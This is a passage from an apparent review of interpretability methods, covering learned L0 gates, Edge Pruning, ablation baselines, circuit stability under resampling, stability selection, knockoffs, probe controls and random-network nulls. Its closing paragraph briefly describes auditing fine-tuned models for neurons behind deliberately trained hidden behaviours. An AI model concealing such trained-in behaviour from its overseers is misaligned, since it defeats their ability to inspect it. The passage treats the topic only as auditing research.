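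An L1 penalty, Σⱼ zⱼ, is the obvious choice, but it shrinks useful gates as well as useless ones. Suppose that setting a useful gate to z adds (1 − z)² to the loss, and that the penalty weight λ is 0.5. The L1 penalty then gives z = 0.75, which leaves a useful component mixed with its replacement. An L0 penalty adds 0.5 for any open gate, whatever its value. The total is 0.5 with the gate fully open and 1 with it closed, so the gate stays fully open.

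A count has no useful gradient, however, and N gates have 2ᴺ possible settings. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by making each gate random and penalising the probability that it is open. Each gate has one adjustable parameter, θ. For every run, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets

s = σ([log(u/(1 − u)) + θ]/β), z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)),

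where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and β controls how close to binary the gates are. Stretching s beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cutting off the ends lets z equal exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that the gate is not zero is σ(θ + β log 11), which changes smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can lower it.

A gate with θ = 0, β = 0.5 and λ = 1 is open with probability 0.77. If the draw is u = 0.6, then z = 0.73, and the model runs with 73% of the component's own output and 27% of the replacement. A backward pass then gives the slope of the loss with respect to z. If the slope is −0.2, opening the gate further would reduce the loss. Since z rises by 0.51 per unit of θ, a learning rate of 1 means that the loss raises θ by 0.10 while the penalty lowers it by 0.18. This leaves θ at −0.08 and makes the gate a little more likely to close. If the slope had been −0.5, the loss would have raised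 θ by 0.26, and θ would have ended at 0.08. The same backward pass updates every gate. After thousands of updates, the researcher rounds the gates to 0 or 1.

### How this differs from a sparse classifier

A sparse classifier makes predictions from recorded activations, whereas with a learned mask the model itself makes the prediction. Every run with a partly closed gate is therefore an intervention on the model. If two neurons have identical activations but only one affects the answer, the L1 penalty can close the other neuron's gate without changing the answer.

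Learning gates inside the model is not a convex problem, so the search can get stuck in a local minimum. In L1-penalised logistic regression, every local minimum is global. Suppose a behaviour needs two heads in sequence, so that the loss is 1 − z₁z₂, where each gate z is 0 when closed and 1 when open, and each open gate adds a penalty of 0.2. The total is 0.4 with both gates open and 1 with both closed. But once both are closed, opening either alone adds to the penalty without reducing the loss, so gradient descent stays there. Researchers therefore usually begin with the gates at least half open and raise the penalty gradually, which makes bad solutions less likely but does not rule them out.

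### Subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, made early use of such gates to test what BERT, an older transformer, had learned about grammar. They gated BERT's neurons, set the weights of neurons with closed gates to zero and trained a small classifier on the output. The resulting subnetworks labelled parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a conventional probe with one hidden layer, and scored 86.9 against 76.7 for parsing sentences. The surviving weights were in lower layers for parts of speech, higher layers for parsing and still higher layers for recognising names, the same order as in earlier probing work.

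*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the gates on edges instead. To gate edges separately, the method has to keep every component's output in a list rather than adding it to the residual stream immediately. A closed edge carries the value from a corrupted prompt, for instance one with different names. The method also has a second set of gates on whole components, because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge gates alone.

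They compared the method on GPT-2 small with ACDC, a greedy search that tests edges one at a time, and EAP, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients. The table shows results on the name-completion task when each method removes about 96.6% of the edges. A lower divergence means the circuit's output is closer to the model's.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
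|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The methods performed much more similarly on simpler tasks. When the task used one sentence template or offered a choice between only two pronouns, Edge Pruning was competitive with the other methods at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Joint optimisation seems to help mainly when the task is complicated enough for edges to interact.

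Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They found one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give worked examples. Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
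|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Worked-examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8 | 87.3 |
| Shared by both circuits | 653 | 72.5 | 68.3 |

The overlap is about 1,700 times what would be expected by chance, so the two kinds of prompt probably rely on many of the same mechanisms. But the shared edges' accuracy of 68% to 73% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would be right about half the time on this task.

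### What replaces a closed component

These results depend on the replacement value. A value from a corrupted prompt keeps later layers' inputs realistic, but it also defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the corrupted prompt swaps one name for a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the correct name to a random name. Corrupted prompts also need to match the originals almost token for token, which is hard to arrange for open-ended behaviour.

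Instead of its value on a corrupted prompt, a closed edge can carry zero, the component's average, its value on a random prompt, or the constant that does the least damage, which Li and Janson call optimal ablation. Gradient descent can learn these constants together with the gates. On the name-completion task, circuits of 1,000 edges had 32% lower divergence with optimal constants than with corrupted prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random prompts. The number of edges a behaviour seems to need therefore depends heavily on the values assigned to the closed edges.

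Li and Janson also compared learned circuits with one that researchers had found by hand. With optimal constants, the best learned circuit of the same size had only 29% lower divergence than the manual one. With the other replacements, learned circuits had 84% to 85% lower divergence and used fewer edges. Li and Janson conclude that the other replacements make the manual circuit look worse than it is. However, learned constants also give the fit more freedom, because they can carry information about the task as a whole, such as a general preference for names, though not about the individual prompt.

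### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used a mask to find heads that carry a request rather than heads that preserve an answer. In one prompt, they asked Llama-70B to find the fruit in a list. In another, they asked for the vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit. A head's query is the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The researchers looked for the heads whose queries, when copied from the first prompt into the second, would make the model choose the fruit.

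Copying one head's query often had too little effect because the other heads counteracted it. Sharma and colleagues therefore used 1,024 examples to train a sparse mask over all heads to raise the fruit's score and lower those of the other items. The mask selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total. On test examples, copying these heads' queries made the model choose the intended item 86% of the time, compared with 0% for 79 random heads.

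The same heads worked nearly as well for finding a person by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and hardly at all for finding a rhyme (4%), so they seem to encode criteria based on meaning but not sound. When the question came before the list, the success rate fell to nearly zero. Further interventions showed that with this order, the model marks each matching item as it reads the list, so it doesn't have to do the matching at the end. A mask found with one prompt format can therefore miss the mechanism the model uses in another.

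### Masks compared with greedy and one-at-a-time selection

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, returned to the L1 penalty. Their gates run the other way, with m = 1 meaning that a component takes its value from the altered prompt. If ℓ is the effect of the intervention, the fit minimises

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σᵢ mᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ).

The last term is largest at m = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it discourages intermediate gate values. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, for example, the two penalties together push gates above 0.55 towards 1 and those below it towards 0. Yan and colleagues found that an earlier method without such a term left many gates near the middle, so rounding them could change the result considerably.

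They looked for heads involved in gender bias by changing "she" to "he" in sentences about occupations. For GPT-2 small, they compared the mask with a greedy search and with a ranking of heads tested one at a time. When each method selected 20% of the 144 heads, the effect was 0.115 for the mask, 0.116 for the greedy search and 0.111 for the ranking. With 28 heads per set, the mask shared about 22 heads with the greedy search (Jaccard index 0.64) and about 17 with the ranking (0.44), compared with about 5 by chance.

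The mask came close to the effect of the greedy search, which takes account of heads already selected, and took 2.6 minutes instead of 68. But the ranking took only 1.5 minutes and had nearly the same effect, so interactions between heads mattered little here. The ranking even had a larger effect than the mask (0.45 compared with 0.37) when selecting 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset.

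With at most 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons selected, the ranking scored 103 and the mask scored 68 million. The score is the factor by which the intervention multiplies the odds of the anti-stereotypical word, minus one. Such an extreme change suggests that the mask found a combination of neurons that pushes the model far outside its normal operation, rather than the place where the model stores a stereotype. Some of the mask's advantage could also come from overfitting, because Yan and colleagues measured the effect on the same data they used to fit the gates.

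### Scores on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced, compares methods on the same models and tasks. It tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. For each, let m be the score of the correct answer minus that of the answer to the altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)],

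where "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. One summary, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. In the original comparison, mask optimisation and gradient attribution did best at finding circuits. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), it also helped to combine several methods and to filter out components whose effects were unstable.

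A mask method from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since taken a large lead, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's private test data, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It has no sparsity penalty, so learned masks do not need an L1 penalty to perform well. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and shifts all the gates' scores by the same constant so that the gates sum to k. Training over all budgets produces a single ranking, from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size. Masks with an L1 or L0 penalty needed a separate fit for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation.

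*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends a version of gradient attribution and offers a learned mask as an alternative. Masks work poorly for very small circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) compared several kinds of mask and found that circuits with fewer than about 45 components gave outputs far from the original model's, whichever method found them.

### Whether a mask finds a circuit or builds one

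A circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means the selected circuits favour the correct answer several times as strongly as the model does. Suppose one head adds 5 to the correct answer's lead and another subtracts 3, so the model's lead is 2. A mask trained to maximise the lead will remove the second head and reach a faithfulness of 2.5, although the model uses both. Training the mask to match the model's output, as Edge Pruning does, removes the reward for dropping such heads, and CMD penalises faithfulness above 1.

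Even a mask that matches the output might assemble a working subnetwork out of parts that the model does not normally use together. The mask that keeps 1,041 of CodeLlama's 3.87 million edges could in principle have memorised the training answers, because it takes about 13,800 bits to specify, while the 3,840 true-or-false answers contain at most 3,840 bits. Testing on new expressions guards against memorisation, and Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test data for all their language tasks. But a subnetwork newly assembled by the fit could also work on new inputs.

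Restricting the gates limits what a mask can learn on its own. Cao and colleagues tied together all the weights in each of BERT's 72 large matrices, which left only 72 yes-or-no choices, too few to plausibly encode a grammar. They still found subnetworks that were accurate at labelling parts of speech and parsing. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses similar reasoning when it fits masks to the same examples it uses to test generalisation, to find out whether a model contains a subnetwork that generalises. Such a subnetwork may show that the ability is present, but not that the intact model uses it. The trained classifier on top can also contribute to the accuracy, and with the less restricted gates, even a BERT with randomly reset layers labelled 87.5% of words correctly.

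Ablating the selected components in the otherwise intact model tests more directly whether the model uses them. When Sharma and colleagues disabled the 79 filter heads, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% after disabling random heads. This is strong evidence that the model uses the filter heads, because they had been selected for their effect when copied between prompts, not for the damage caused by removing them. But disabling the 21 heads selected for checking whether a list contains a certain kind of item left accuracy at 98.6%, so the model must have another way of doing that task.

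To test Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each selected edge from the full model and, separately, from the circuit. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, in nearly linear proportion. Some edges affected only the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. The method also recovered every edge of the known circuits in two tiny transformers compiled from hand-written programs, but those models may contain much less redundancy than trained ones. In GPT-2 small, 12 runs from different random starting points found circuits that were about equally faithful but overlapped only partly, typically with a Jaccard index of 0.5 to 0.7. Several sets of edges can therefore reproduce the behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

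### Training the model to be sparse

Applying the penalty while the model is still learning can avoid some of this ambiguity. Louizos and colleagues designed their gates to be trained together with the weights, so that the finished network would need fewer weights. In weight-sparse transformers, training holds most weights at exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Another approach continues training an already trained model with a penalty on attention connections, so that each token draws on fewer others.

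In all these cases the weights can adapt to the missing connections. A mask on a finished model must select among redundant paths, whereas a penalty during training discourages the model from developing or keeping them. Any circuit found later has fewer possible edges, and closed connections need no replacement values because they are absent from the model. But the circuit describes the sparse model, and a model trained without the penalty may perform the same task differently. Using the sparse circuit to explain that model would require interventions on it too.

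## Resampling and null-model studies: does the same selection return

Sparse classifiers, random ablations and learned masks all produce a list of components from one set of prompts. If the list describes the model, repeating the search on new prompts should produce a similar list, and the search should select nothing when there is nothing to find. The neurons selected to predict hallucinations only partly pass the first check, since about a third of them change between resamples. Researchers have applied both checks to other methods, including those that select components by causal effect.

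### How much a circuit changes with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied circuits built from causal scores. An edge's score on a prompt is the change in the model's output when that edge alone takes its value from a corrupted prompt. Researchers average each edge's scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. Because an average over a few hundred prompts estimates the average over all prompts of that kind, the resulting circuit is also an estimate.

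In GPT-2 small, where exact scores could feasibly be computed, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of 5% of the mean for the exact scores and 10% or more for EAP. Edges far above the cut-off should therefore stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled, while edges close to it may be selected in one sample and not in another. The circuit can still change a great deal if many edges have similar scores near the cut-off.

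Méloux and colleagues measured this by repeating the whole search on varied data. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: name completion, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. The table gives averages over models and tasks for EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

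| Data for the repeated search | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges at a Jaccard index of 0.56, and 89% at 0.80. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than using new ones. One possible reason is that a bootstrap resample contains fewer distinct prompts than a fresh dataset of the same size. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the simple prompts for subject–verb agreement.

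The choice of settings mattered even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method and compared each version's circuit with a median circuit summarising all seven. On the year task, one version's circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. Going by the reported sizes, these circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three. The index could not exceed 0.36 for circuits of these sizes, so the difference in size partly explains the low figure. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. On name completion, the lowest index was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of nine and six. Those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more, so neither explains the behaviour well, and their instability is little evidence about whether a better circuit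 would be found again.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. This threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Two eight-edge circuits that differ in one edge score 0.78, below the threshold, while two 400-edge circuits that differ in 40 edges score 0.82. The index also counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when a core set of edges is stable.

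Some circuits reach this level. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using three sets of prompts for each model. The circuits from different prompt sets had a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0, although three searches are a weaker test than 100 resamples. Circuits made of random edges did not restore the behaviour.

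An unstable list can also produce a stable intervention. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selected edges between sparse-autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B and averaged the latents' directions into vectors to steer the model. Across two samples of prompts, the edges selected for sycophancy had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Near-duplicate edges can replace each other without changing the average much. In this case the direction is better supported than the list of edges.

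### Different templates, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG scores an edge. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the edge's activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The edge changes the output by 2, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effects, whereas EAP-IG may not.

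CEAP and EAP-IG were tested on four models and three tasks, with four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. Better scoring can therefore remove some of the variation due to sampling.

The selected circuit still varies with the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because there is no limit to the number of templates. In one case, they patched in a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

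The Jaccard index of 0.80 under paraphrase may not contradict this, because it leaves out subject–verb agreement and compares circuits averaged over many prompts. If half the prompts rely on edge A and the other half on edge B, the average will include both edges every time, although no prompt uses both. A circuit can therefore be very stable under resampling and still describe a mixture of mechanisms. Comparing circuits from single templates would reveal such a mixture.

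Training a model with few non-zero weights does not clearly make the same circuit return across templates. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the increase may only mean that a sparser model reuses the same parts for many tasks.

### Stability selection

A researcher can also use instability to decide which features to keep. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, fit the Lasso to a random half of the observations, record which features it selects, and repeat with new halves about 100 times. They keep the features selected in at least a fraction π of the fits, where π is usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Chen and colleagues use the same idea to look for neurons responsible for invented references.

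The method comes with a limit on false selections. Let p be the number of candidate features, q the average number that each fit selects, and V the number of false features in the final set. For π above one half,

E(V) ≤ q² / [(2π − 1)p].

To see why, suppose the Lasso selects any given false feature with probability at most q/p, as it would if it chose q features at random. If the data are split into two independent halves, the Lasso selects the feature in both with probability at most (q/p)². Now suppose that, over many such splits, the feature appears in 90% of the fits. It is missing from 10% of the halves, so at most 20% of the pairs include a half without it, and it appears in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. In general, a feature that appears in a share π of the fits appears in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. The expected value of this second share is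 at most (q/p)², so by Markov's inequality it reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p false features gives the bound.

Furlanello and colleagues had 37,401 brain connections and 252 trials. A Lasso fitted to 126 trials can select at most 126 connections, so with π = 0.9 and a fixed penalty strength, the expected number of false selections would be at most 126²/(0.8 × 37,401) = 0.53. For the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the bound would stay below 1 as long as each fit selected at most 527 neurons.

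These figures depend on the Lasso being equally likely to select any false feature. A neuron that is never active counts towards p but can't be selected. If nine tenths of the candidates were like this, the true limit would be ten times higher. Correlation is a worse problem because it can cause systematic false selections, whereas resampling exposes only accidental ones. In Zhao and Yu's three-feature example, the Lasso selects the false feature even with unlimited data, so it would also select it in nearly every half-sample.

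Meinshausen and Bühlmann use the randomised Lasso, which gives each feature a randomly increased penalty in each fit. A false feature that stands in for true ones then loses its advantage in some fits. They prove that the randomised Lasso can find the true set of features even when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided no small group of features is too nearly redundant and the true coefficients are large enough.

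Stability selection was tested with both the ordinary and the randomised Lasso on 115 samples of bacteria with 4,088 genes, with the rate of vitamin B2 production as the outcome. The values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so that only those six could be related to the outcome. A Lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. In stability selection with the ordinary Lasso, the first four genes to enter were all unshuffled, and with the randomised Lasso all six unshuffled genes entered before any shuffled gene.

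Near-duplicates can still each miss the threshold if the Lasso selects different ones in different resamples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition also covers groups, so a researcher can count how often the Lasso selects at least one member. The result is evidence for the group, not for a particular neuron.

The guaranteed limit on expected false selections makes stability selection miss true features. Huang, Muller and Tarr (2025), in *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection*, ran simulations with 100 observations and 500 features, 10 of them true. With a limit of five expected false selections and a strong signal, their version of stability selection selected an average of only 3.9 features. The limit held in every simulation, but a feature's absence from the list was weak evidence that it was irrelevant.

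A later variant, presented in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), avoids the assumption about false features. It instead limits the expected number of selected features that the original method would rarely choose on a random half of the data. This guarantee concerns only repeatability, so it does not rule out features that are selected consistently for the wrong reason.

### Knockoffs

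Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false features in the selected set. For each original feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. A false feature then has no advantage over its knockoff in predicting the label.

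The researcher fits a sparse classifier to both sets of columns and calculates Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where β̃ⱼ is the knockoff's coefficient. For a false feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many of those with W ≥ t are false. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ r,

where r is the chosen rate. At a rate of 10%, the list must contain at least ten features or none, because the numerator is never below 1. A list of nine hallucination neurons could not pass at this rate, however well they predicted.

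Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to sparse-autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents with an L1-penalised logistic regression, and the method selected 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents tested encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

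The second half of this conclusion does not follow. This method counts a feature as false if it is irrelevant in decoding, meaning that it adds nothing to the prediction once all the others are known. Two identical latents therefore both count as false, and the disturbance channel in Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example counts as true.

The 10% rate is also uncertain. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but one of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of inputs. A column of mostly zeros is easy to tell from a Gaussian one, so swapping them changes the distribution. Knockoffs are drawn at random and the study used only one seed, so another run might give a different list. The reported 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training data.

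Even with perfect knockoffs, the result would concern only prediction, because the labels describe the reviews rather than Pythia's behaviour and Enkhbayar did not intervene on the latents. Stability selection and knockoffs limit false claims that a feature helps to predict, but not false claims that changing the feature would change the model's behaviour.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

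They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4), so the first layer's higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify words there.

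*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a model that only memorises words would do best on such a control task. "Love" always has the same label in the control task, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore tests for only one shortcut, memorising words.

Researchers can design controls for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer directly. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control assigned each position a random label, shared by all its states. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an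 average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position. For a sparse classifier of refusals, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among prompts written from the same template.

### The dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal appeared to respond to the task. It tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent tests at the 5% level, about 500 would be significant by chance.

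*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. The paper replaces all the model's weights with random numbers, leaving nothing it learned in training, and feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlate with the sentiment of the reviews at the 5% level. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, as it would have for the salmon. But a probe fitted to the activations also predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance, and no such correction removes that result. Random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate sentiment.

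The paper therefore compares a trained network with 100 random ones rather than with guessing. If k of the B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so the lowest possible p-value with 100 networks is about 0.01. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

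In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks in this test kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that the model adds geographical information to what the embeddings already contain.

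If a probe does no better on a trained network than on random ones, it gives no evidence that training put the information in the layer, though the layer may still contain it. A researcher could test hallucination neurons the same way, by running the recorded questions and answers through a randomised copy of the model and fitting the same sparse classifier. If this classifier predicted false answers nearly as well as the original one, the original neurons might only be responding to the wording.

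Another of the paper's suggested nulls, a random rotation of the activations, is especially useful for sparse selection. Rotation preserves all the information, so a ridge classifier does equally well on the rotated activations. But each rotated coordinate mixes all the original neurons. If a sparse classifier needs no more rotated coordinates than neurons to reach the same accuracy, the short list of neurons it selects is not evidence that individual neurons are special.

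### Underspecified and overdetermined explanations

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data and a suitable null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two forms. A predictive explanation is underspecified when many classifiers fit the recorded activations equally well. A causal explanation is overdetermined when each of several pathways in the model can produce the behaviour on its own, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. The remedy for underspecification is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for instance with a penalty, and the remedy for overdetermination is to use more kinds of intervention.

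The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A circuit that keeps only A and sets B to zero always outputs X, so it matches the full model perfectly. The circuit with only B and the circuit with both also match it perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components but leaves the other two tied.

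An extra intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0, changes the full model's output to 1. The circuit with only B leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

A sparsity penalty would have ruled out that circuit, because the second component increases the penalty without improving the match on ordinary inputs. Resampling might not expose the mistake, because if the software always breaks the tie in favour of A, every resample returns A and the Jaccard index is 1. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but in a large model the backup pathways may depend on the prompt, and finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

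## Comparisons between models: what stands in for anatomy

Repeating a search on new prompts can show whether a list of components is stable within one model. Checking the list in a second model also requires knowing which components in that model correspond to those in the first. Brain researchers get most of this correspondence from anatomy. Neural networks have no anatomy, and the possible substitutes depend on how the two models are related.

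### What an atlas provides

A brain atlas divides the brain into numbered regions. Software aligns each person's scan with a standard brain, so region 12 covers roughly the same tissue in everyone, and the edge between regions 12 and 40 always joins the same two places. Each column of the feature table therefore has the same meaning in every row, so researchers can fit one model to data from many people, and another laboratory with the same atlas can test the result. Arroyo-Relión and colleagues could apply a classifier trained on one schizophrenia dataset to the other only because both datasets used the same 264 regions.

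A shared atlas also makes disagreement informative. The edges selected most often from those two datasets did not overlap. Because an edge refers to the same connection in both, this is evidence against the claim that those particular edges mark the disease. If the columns were numbered arbitrarily, two lists of 15 edges out of about 34,700 would almost never overlap, even if both studies had found the same connections.

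The correspondence is only approximate, because people differ in how their brains fold and in where functional areas lie relative to the folds. Connectivity also differs between people in lasting ways. In 2015, Emily Finn and colleagues used scans of 126 people from two days and matched people's resting scans across the days with more than 90% accuracy, using connectivity alone. A classifier has to distinguish the effects of a diagnosis from these stable individual differences.

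The edges available for selection also depend on the atlas. Suppose the front half of a region correlates with a distant region at 0.6 and the back half at −0.6. An atlas that separates the halves gives two strong edges. If the halves have equal variance, an atlas that merges them gives one edge with a correlation of zero, and no penalty can recover the two original correlations. The brain studies described earlier used atlases or grids with 137 to 347 regions, so their edge lists cannot be compared directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an influential study in which research groups reached different results from the same brain data and the same question. The choice of atlas is one of the analysis choices that can produce such differences.

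### One model and its fine-tuned versions

Within a fixed model, an index identifies a component more exactly than any atlas identifies a brain region. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same incoming and outgoing weights in every copy of the model, and anyone who downloads the model can find and test it. If two studies of this model select different neurons, the difference cannot come from imperfect alignment.

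Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model's weights and changes them gradually. It doesn't reorder the neurons, so the neuron at a given index should largely keep its function. The neurons shared by Gemma and MedGemma fit this expectation, as do the transfer of H-Neurons to base models and the two arithmetic heads, L16H21 and L15H13, that separate studies found in Llama3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. If the two Llama models were unrelated, the chance of both heads having the same positions in each would be about one in a million, which suggests that the later model inherited weights from the earlier one.

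*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this correspondence for auditing. It compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version to look for the neurons behind hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the model. It concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had after pretraining.

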